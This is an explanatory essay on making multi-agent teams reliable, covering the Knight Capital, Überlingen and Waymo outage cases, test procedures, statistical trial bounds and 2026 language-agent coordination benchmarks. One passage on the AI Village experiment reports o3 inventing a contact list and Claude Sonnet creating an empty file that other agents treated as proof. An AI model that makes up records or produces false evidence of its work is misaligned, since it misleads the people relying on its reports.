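Adding more steps to a joint action can increase the risk if the agents pause between them. Suppose two robots are holding a beam, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing its grip every second. Ten five-second pauses add 50 seconds of holding, during which there is a 9.5% chance that at least one robot lets go. Pauses are most useful early on, when a fault will be noticeable but can do little harm.

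The team must also be able to undo the steps safely. In August 2012, an attempt to undo an update worsened a failure that cost the brokerage Knight Capital more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission described the failure in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight consented to the order without admitting or denying the findings.

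Knight was updating the software that sent its orders to the stock market, so that its customers could take part in a new trading programme. The software ran on eight servers. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of them, and Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check.

The missing update was dangerous because the new code reused an old marker on orders. The marker now meant "use the new programme", but it had once activated Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones and kept sending them until it had filled the original. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter that stopped this process, without retesting Power Peg.

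On August 1, seven servers handled the marked orders correctly. The eighth activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the market regardless of how many had already gone through. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades of over 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of unwanted stock and owing about $3.15 billion of other stock.

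While the trading continued, Knight's staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that had it. But marked orders were still arriving, and without the new code they activated Power Peg on those servers too. The rollback made the eight servers consistent again by leaving the harmful version on all of them.

Knight's case shows that a designer should check what state the team would be in after an undo before relying on it. The old code had been harmless while no marked orders were coming in. Once those orders began arriving, going back to the old code was no longer a safe default, but disconnecting from the market would have prevented new trades from adding to the losses. The SEC concluded that Knight's technical staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

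Knight had installed the new code in stages, on a few servers at a time, starting on July 27. But the trading programme did not begin until August 1, so the new code had no programme orders to handle during the earlier stages. A stage is useful only if it tests the part that might fail. Knight could have begun the programme with a few small orders and compared the number of shares customers had asked for with the number the servers were trading.

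Knight also had warnings and a limit that did not stop the unwanted trades. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails mentioning an error with Power Peg, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. The account where the trades accumulated had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to any automatic control, and the final positions totaled more than 3,000 times that amount. Knight later agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case (SEC, 2013).

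### The point of no return

As a joint action proceeds, stopping usually becomes more costly. The point of no return is the moment after which it is worse than continuing. If A is the payoff from stopping now, the team should continue only if its chance of success is above

(A − F) / (S − F)

This is the break-even rule with A in place of D. For the beam, with F = −10, the threshold might change like this:

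| Where the beam is | Payoff from stopping | Continue if the chance of success is above |
|---|---|---|
| On the ground | 2 | 0.6 |
| At knee height | 0 | 0.5 |
| At shoulder height | −4 | 0.3 |
| Over an open trench | −8 | 0.1 |

Suppose a motor overheats and the chance of success drops to 0.4. The robots should put the beam down if it is at knee height but carry on if it is at shoulder height. If the chance drops to 0.05, they should stop even over the trench. The point of no return therefore depends on the fault, so a designer needs to work it out for each likely one.

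The pilot in Orlando faced this kind of decision while drones were already falling. According to the NTSB, the pilot considered the steps needed to pause the show, the recovery of the drones in the air and their planned flight paths, and judged it safest to let the show continue. The remaining drones finished and landed without further incident. The pilot's choice suggests that the operator had no quick way to stop hundreds of drones safely, though the outcome doesn't prove the choice was right, since nobody knows what a pause would have done.

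Aborting is also a joint action, and it can cause an accident if one robot lowers its end of the beam while the other keeps walking. The team needs to know who can call an abort, how the others will hear about it and what each robot will do next. It also needs a deadline for calling an abort that leaves enough time to stop. If repeated messages take up to half a second to get through and setting the beam down takes two seconds, the last safe moment to call an abort is 2.5 seconds before the point of no return.

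Letting any robot abort a lift makes a dangerous one easier to stop, but also causes more false alarms. If each of ten robots independently calls a false abort in 1% of safe lifts, the team abandons almost 10% of them. A designer might accept that rate while the beam is near the ground, where a false alarm wastes only a little time, then require two robots to agree once stopping would do more harm.

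### Who has the last word

On July 1, 2002, two aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany because their crews followed instructions from different sources. All 71 people on board died. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency, reconstructs the final minute.

A Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet were flying at 36,000 feet on crossing paths. Both had TCAS, a system that detects nearby aircraft and tells pilots how to avoid them. When two equipped aircraft get too close, their units coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other hears "descend".

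The air traffic controller noticed the danger late. He was working alone at two screens, with his main telephone lines switched off and a visual collision warning unavailable because of maintenance. Forty-three seconds before the collision, he began telling the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, as they were starting down, TCAS told them to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend.

The Boeing's crew followed their TCAS command to descend. In the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out the TCAS command to climb, but the captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then repeated his instruction to descend. Both aircraft descended until they collided at 34,890 feet.

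The BFU concluded that the controller's instruction would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. The TCAS instructions should also have separated the aircraft if both crews had obeyed them. The aircraft collided because one crew carried out its part of the TCAS plan while the other followed the controller's instruction.

Messages that might have exposed the mismatch did not get through. The Boeing's crew reported their TCAS descent 13 seconds before the collision, but the controller did not hear it, partly because another aircraft was calling him on a different frequency. Controllers in Karlsruhe, Germany, had also seen the danger and tried eleven times to telephone him, without success.

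The rules had not settled whether a TCAS instruction took priority over one from air traffic control. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, told pilots not to manoeuvre against a TCAS instruction, but did so in a volume of mainly technical specifications. Another ICAO document left the choice of action to the pilot's best judgement. The Tupolev's operations manual described air traffic control as the most important means of avoiding collisions.

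The design lesson is to fix one order of authority in advance and make every agent follow it. In October 2002 the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to obey TCAS even when a controller tells them to do the opposite, unless that would be too dangerous. In 2004 it added that pilots should never manoeuvre against a TCAS instruction. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organization, gives TCAS instructions precedence over everything except fundamentals such as avoiding the ground. According to Code7700's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, an account on a website for pilots, ICAO now also gives TCAS priority over controllers.

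Giving TCAS priority over the controller is the better rule, although always putting the controller first might also have saved these two aircraft. TCAS gives both crews coordinated instructions at almost the same moment, whereas the controller had spoken only to the Tupolev and could not see what TCAS had told either crew. For a team of robots, the same reasoning favours giving the final decision to whichever part of the system can reach every agent in time, even if another part has better information.

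### When the default is unsafe

Many of these measures require a safe fallback, which a team may not have. At Überlingen, the two aircraft were at nearly the same altitude on crossing paths, so doing nothing would probably have been as bad as acting inconsistently. In other tasks, the fallback is safe when one agent uses it but not when hundreds do.

Waymo's driverless taxis ran into this problem in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, when a power cut affected nearly a third of the city and darkened many traffic lights. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes wait for a remote worker to confirm that they can go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the company introduced these checks out of caution when its service was new. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requested confirmation at once that answers were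 delayed, and some of the waiting cars added to the congestion.

Waymo (2026) gave California's utilities regulator a more detailed account. The cars had no notable trouble during the first few hours. At about 3 p.m., Waymo began returning some cars to their depots because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above usual and replies slowed. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended its service and stepped up its efforts to park or recall cars. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Not all of the stops were at dark signals, and some were due to ordinary traffic.

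SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. SFCTA also reports over 1,500 stalled taxis, but that appears to be the number of stops, since Waymo had only 829 cars in the area.

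A backlog like this can build up suddenly. Suppose 20 remote workers can each answer two requests a minute. They can keep up with 35 requests a minute, but at 50 the queue grows by ten cars a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting and a new request takes seven and a half minutes to reach the front. The real figures may be quite different, but they aren't known because Waymo declined to tell the city how many remote workers it has for each car.

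The cars also blocked one another. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, clearing such a jam may mean moving certain cars first, which is hard if the system treats each car as independent. One car that stops and waits may only hold up the traffic behind it, but when hundreds do so, the effect depends on where they all are, so the safe default becomes a joint action that can fail in its own way.

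The team still needs a default, but this is a good reason to design it as carefully as the joint action. A designer has to estimate D for the whole team taking the default at once, and check whether the agents would then compete for the same resource, such as a remote worker, a parking space or a radio channel. If they would, some of them need a different default. Waymo eventually told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to the depots in waves. Parking at the kerb is a much better default than stopping in the middle of a junction, though it takes longer and needs a free space.

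If every available default is bad, then under the formulas the joint action is worth attempting at a lower chance of success. Waymo has moved in this direction. It can now tell its cars that a region has lost power, which reduces the number of requests they make for help. Waymo's director of product management explained at a city hearing that cars told about a regional outage do not need to ask for help at dark signals (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Waymo has also set up an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, so that its staff can step in earlier.

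The change reduces needless caution, but it also removes some human checks at junctions where a mistake could injure someone. One wrong message about an outage could also now affect every car in the region. Waymo could limit that risk by having each car check the message against its own camera images and request help only when the two don't match.

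## Testing a team before it is used

Waymo's cars could stop and wait safely one at a time, but the weakness of that default appeared only when hundreds of cars did it at once. Testing only the joint action would miss such a problem. A designer also needs to test the safe default, and to run trials in which something goes wrong at a bad moment.

### A test procedure

The steps below use the beam-lifting robots, but they also suit software agents.

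1. Measure the safe default. The whole team takes it together, in the numbers planned for real use. The average payoff is D.
2. Measure a single agent, if one can do the task. One robot cannot lift the beam, but one coding agent can often write both halves of a program. If it does as well as the team, the designer has little reason to risk a split.
3. Run the full team in ordinary conditions, and record whether each trial ends in success, partial execution or the safe default.
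4. Drop messages, one at a time and then several together.
5. Freeze one agent before the lift, during it, and close to the point of no return.
6. Delay one agent, by a little more each time.
7. Swap one agent for another developer's, or for an older version of the same software, since agents that do well in self-play can fail in cross-play.

Dropping messages on purpose is much quicker than waiting for a radio to lose them. Two robots using two-phase commit exchange three messages, so a tester can test what happens when each one is lost in an afternoon.

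A delayed robot can do more damage than one that freezes completely. Suppose robot A abandons a joint lift if robot B has not answered within two seconds. If B has frozen, neither robot lifts. But if B answers after 2.5 seconds and then lifts, B lifts alone. The most useful delays to test are therefore those just past a time limit.

These trials can be expensive, because a team that splits on 5% of lifts would drop the beam about 15 times in 300 trials. To limit the damage, the robots can practise with a foam beam or a safety line, and software agents can work on a copy of the database. The tester then has to estimate separately what the same failure would do with the real beam or data.

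### What an average score hides

Three teams could all average 8 on the beam task:

| Team | Succeeds | Waits | Splits | Payoff from a split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0% | 10% | −10 |
| B | 98.2% | 0% | 1.8% | −100 |
| C | 75% | 25% | 0% | none occurred |

Team A needs to split less often, team B needs a safety line, and team C may be too cautious. A designer who saw only the average would not know which problem to fix, so the test record should give the number of attempts, the number of splits and the loss from each split.

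Trained agents show the same problem. Cardei, Landers and Doryab (2026), in *Coordination Matters*, built a simulation in which agents choose tasks on a grid, travel to them and carry them out. If several agents choose the same task at once, the nearest keeps it and the others lose a turn. The researchers compared learning methods in pairs across nine versions of the simulation. In 121 of the 276 comparisons, the two methods' average returns were within 1% of each other. In 38 of those 121, one method's agents lost at least twice as many turns to conflicts as the other's.

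The researchers then retrained three methods with a penalty for each agent that lost a task to a teammate. The conflict rate fell by 22.4% for a factorised form of Q-learning, 11.7% for QMIX and 3.8% for independent Q-learning. Task return, measured without the penalty, changed by less than 0.4% for every method, so measuring return alone would have missed the drop in conflicts.

Return barely changed because a conflict in this simulation wastes only a turn. In a warehouse where two robots heading for the same shelf might collide, a 22% cut in conflicts could matter a great deal. A tester should therefore recalculate the score using the losses expected in real use. This is possible only if conflicts are recorded separately.

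Cardei and colleagues also count conflicts separately from the turns lost to them. If five agents choose the same task, that counts as one conflict and four lost turns.

A low count can also mean that the agents are hardly working. In a simulated warehouse with four robots, MAPPO had a cancelled-movement rate of 0.0016, but its robots made just 0.12 deliveries per episode. Independent PPO's rate was about 14 times as high, at 0.0227, but its robots made 2.7 deliveries per episode, more than 22 times as many.

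### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose a team attempts the lift N times without a split. Its true split rate, p, may still be above zero, since even an unreliable team can have a lucky run. If the trials are independent, the chance of N clean ones is (1 − p)ᴺ. The 95% upper bound on the split rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for small p the bound is close to 3/N. A team therefore needs about 300 clean trials to support a claim that its split rate is under 1%. Thirty clean trials rule out only rates above about 10%.

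The break-even probability determines how low the bound must be. If every attempt ends in either success or a split, lifting is better than waiting when the split rate is below 1 minus that probability.

| Requirement for the beam | Highest acceptable split rate | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| Better than waiting, F = −10 | 40% | 6 |
| Better than waiting, F = −100 | 7.3% | 40 |
| Better than waiting, F = −2,010 because a fall wrecks the robots | 0.4% | about 755 |
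| A fixed limit of one split in 10,000 | 0.01% | about 30,000 |

Only attempts count towards these totals, so a team that always waits provides no evidence about its split rate. If a team attempts the lift in 100 of 300 trials, waits in the rest and never splits, the bound is 3%, not the 1% that 300 attempts would give.

A good team can easily fail a test that allows no splits. A team that splits once in 200 attempts on average has a true rate of half the 1% limit, but it has a 78% chance of splitting at least once in 300 trials. A longer test can allow one or two splits, since one split in about 475 trials, or two in about 630, also supports a claim that the true rate is under 1%.

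The designer should set the length of the test in advance, because almost any team would eventually pass if the count restarted after every split until 300 clean trials came up in a row. If the designer repairs the fault that caused a split, however, the count should start again, since the earlier trials were run on a different team.

Repeated trials may also provide less information than the same number of independent trials. Suppose a tester runs 30 lifts in each of ten rooms, and the room's layout determines whether the robots split. The test then has only ten independent trials, and if the robots never split, the upper bound on the probability of a split is 26%.

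### What forced faults add

A clean record can't be used to estimate F, because nothing has gone wrong. A tester can estimate F by forcing splits, but a few may not be enough. If one dropped beam in ten lands on something valuable, as in the earlier example, a tester who forces ten splits has a 35% chance of never seeing this happen. The tester would then estimate the break-even probability at 0.6 instead of 0.72. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires 29 forced splits.

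Forced faults also help to estimate the overall split rate. The tester measures how often the team splits under each fault, then multiplies by how often that fault should occur in use. With invented figures, the calculation might look like this:

| Condition | Share of lifts in use | Split rate in that condition | Contribution to overall split rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 92% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
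| Lost message | 5% | 4% | 0.20% |
| Delayed partner | 2% | 20% | 0.40% |
| Frozen partner | 0.5% | 90% | 0.45% |
| Unfamiliar partner | 0.5% | 50% | 0.25% |
| All lifts | 100% | | about 1.4% |

A split rate of 1.4% is well below the 7.3% limit for F = −100, but too high if a fall would wreck the robots. In the table, frozen partners affect only one lift in 200 but cause about a third of the splits, so they are the first thing to fix.

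The result depends on the figures in the second column, which laboratory trials cannot provide. If partners freeze four times as often as expected, the overall rate doubles to about 2.7%. The calculation also leaves out faults nobody thought of. Supporting the 0.1% in the first row would take about 3,000 trials without a failure.

### Why good results may not carry over

The 3/N bound applies only to conditions like those in the test. Suppose a robot sends the lift order only once, over a radio that loses one message in 1,000 in the test hall and one in ten on a building site. The robots have a 74% chance of completing 300 trials in the hall without a split. On the site they would split on about 10% of lifts, which is too often if F is −100.

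Testing in stages that move closer to real use reduces this risk. In *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government, the Gradient Institute suggests starting in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes can do no outside harm. The first tests use few agents and a limited set of actions, and the organisation slowly adds complexity as its trust in the safeguards grows. The institute lists this as one of several options, which each organisation can choose from based on its risks and costs.

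It also suggests deliberately causing faults wherever agents exchange work or rely on outside services, such as unavailable agents, late replies, malformed messages, corrupted intermediate results and contradictory tool outputs. For each fault, the tester measures whether the system contains it, amplifies it or recovers from it. For example, if one robot freezes while a team is holding a beam, the team contains the fault by aborting safely, but amplifies it if the abort makes the other robots let go at different times.

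The institute argues for testing the whole system because individually safe agents can still form an unsafe team. But whole-system tests also have limits. The number of possible situations grows rapidly with the number of agents. The same starting point can lead to different results, so testers have to repeat their trials. Agents also adapt to one another, and an organisation may add agents or connections after the test. The institute sees a wide gap between what testers evaluate and what happens in use.

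Some failures also take longer to develop than a typical trial. The institute describes a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which language-model agents share files and a group chat. In mid-2025, while four agents were organising an event, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. They searched for the list over four days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. A one-hour test could have ended after the empty file was created but before any harm was visible.

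If a person can stop the team, the test should include that person. The institute suggests inserting known errors into the work that reviewers approve and counting how many they catch at the workload expected in use. In the beam example, a supervisor who notices every tilting beam while watching one team may miss some while watching ten.

### What tests of language-model teams measure

Three benchmarks from 2026 cover parts of this procedure. *CooperBench*, from January, compares a team with a single agent on 652 tasks from 12 open-source software libraries. Each task involves adding two features. GPT-5 completed 315 tasks when one agent added both features and 183 when two agents added one each. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 307 and 168, respectively. Across all five models, the number of completed tasks fell 46%, from 1,039 to 558.

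Khatua and colleagues also tested larger teams on 46 of the tasks. The success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30% with four. A designer who tests a pair should therefore not assume that a larger team will do as well.

*The Collaboration Tax*, from August, separates the difficulty of combining information from the difficulty of working with a partner. Sun and colleagues gave 11 models 32 kinds of puzzle, with 50 runs of each. Besides the full problem, they gave a single agent the same two partial views that a pair would receive. The average scores, out of 1, were:

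| Puzzle type | One agent, full problem | One agent, both partial views | Two agents, one view each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding paths and positions | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Tracing relationships | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Satisfying constraints | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.74 |

A single agent lost little when it had to combine the views, so between 80% and 86% of the loss came from working as a pair. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did better in pairs on the constraint puzzles. Instructing the agents to cite sources, ask their partner a specific question, write out the combined facts and recheck the answer recovered about 38% of the loss (95% interval about 24% to 52%).

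The third benchmark, from June, has a longer and more open task. Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, placed teams of three in a survival game called ALEM, where agents explore, trade, build and fight. Some tasks need several agents to act on the same turn, and others need one agent to finish what another started within a time limit. The table gives scores at the hardest setting, as percentages of the maximum reward:

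| Team | Ordinary tasks | Coordination tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.8 | 17.5 | 15.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.8 | 4.2 | 8.6 |
| Average of 13 language models | 5.6 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| Best agents trained for a billion steps | 13.6 | 17.6 | 15.3 |
| Scripted agents that see the whole game | 7.3 | 17.0 | 11.4 |
| Three of the researchers, one session | 24.4 | 18.9 | 22.1 |

GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as Gemini on ordinary tasks but much worse on coordination, so a test of individual skill would have poorly predicted how it worked in a team. The people had only one session at this setting and used 455 of the 10,000 available steps, so their score is at best a rough measure of human performance.

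Two of the benchmarks test the extreme case of dropped messages, in which the agents cannot communicate at all. In ALEM, this cut Gemini's coordination score from 17.5% to 5.3%, and the smaller Gemma 4 31B's from 8.8% to 3.8%. In *CooperBench*, it made no significant difference to success. Messages helped the coding agents avoid editing the same lines, but the agents often failed to agree on what the code should do. One pair exchanged ten messages about where to make their edits but never settled whether a new option should be on or off by default.

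Swapping partners also changed the results. Tessera and colleagues formed six teams of different models and compared each team's score with the average its members achieved when paired with copies of themselves. All six teams did worse on coordination, by 3.3 percentage points on average, although five did better on ordinary tasks. In Sun and colleagues' puzzles, two copies of GPT-5 averaged 0.93 and two copies of the much weaker GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.35. Mixed pairs averaged between 0.71 and 0.76, depending on which model spoke first.

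### Worse than doing nothing

On these benchmarks, teams mostly do worse than one agent or score far below the maximum. Neither result means that a team would have done better by not acting. In ALEM, *CooperBench* and the puzzles, no team can score below one that does nothing, so none of the three can measure net harm.

The clearest evidence of net harm comes from games that penalise mismatches. Some unfamiliar partners scored below zero on average in Cat and Dog and in Overcooked V2, although they could have done better by playing safe or, presumably, by not moving.

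*CooperBench* contains at least one example that looks like net harm, although the benchmark counts it as an ordinary failure. Two agents changed the image-processing library Pillow without messaging each other. Their changes merged, but the combined program crashed while loading its main image module, probably because two parts each needed the other to load first. The untouched library would have loaded normally. Khatua and colleagues give this as an illustration and do not count how many merges broke working software.

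A tester could make that count by running the library's original tests on the merged code. If a test that passed before the agents started now fails, the agents have broken something that worked. An untouched library would then score D, and a merge that broke existing functions without adding the new ones would score lower.
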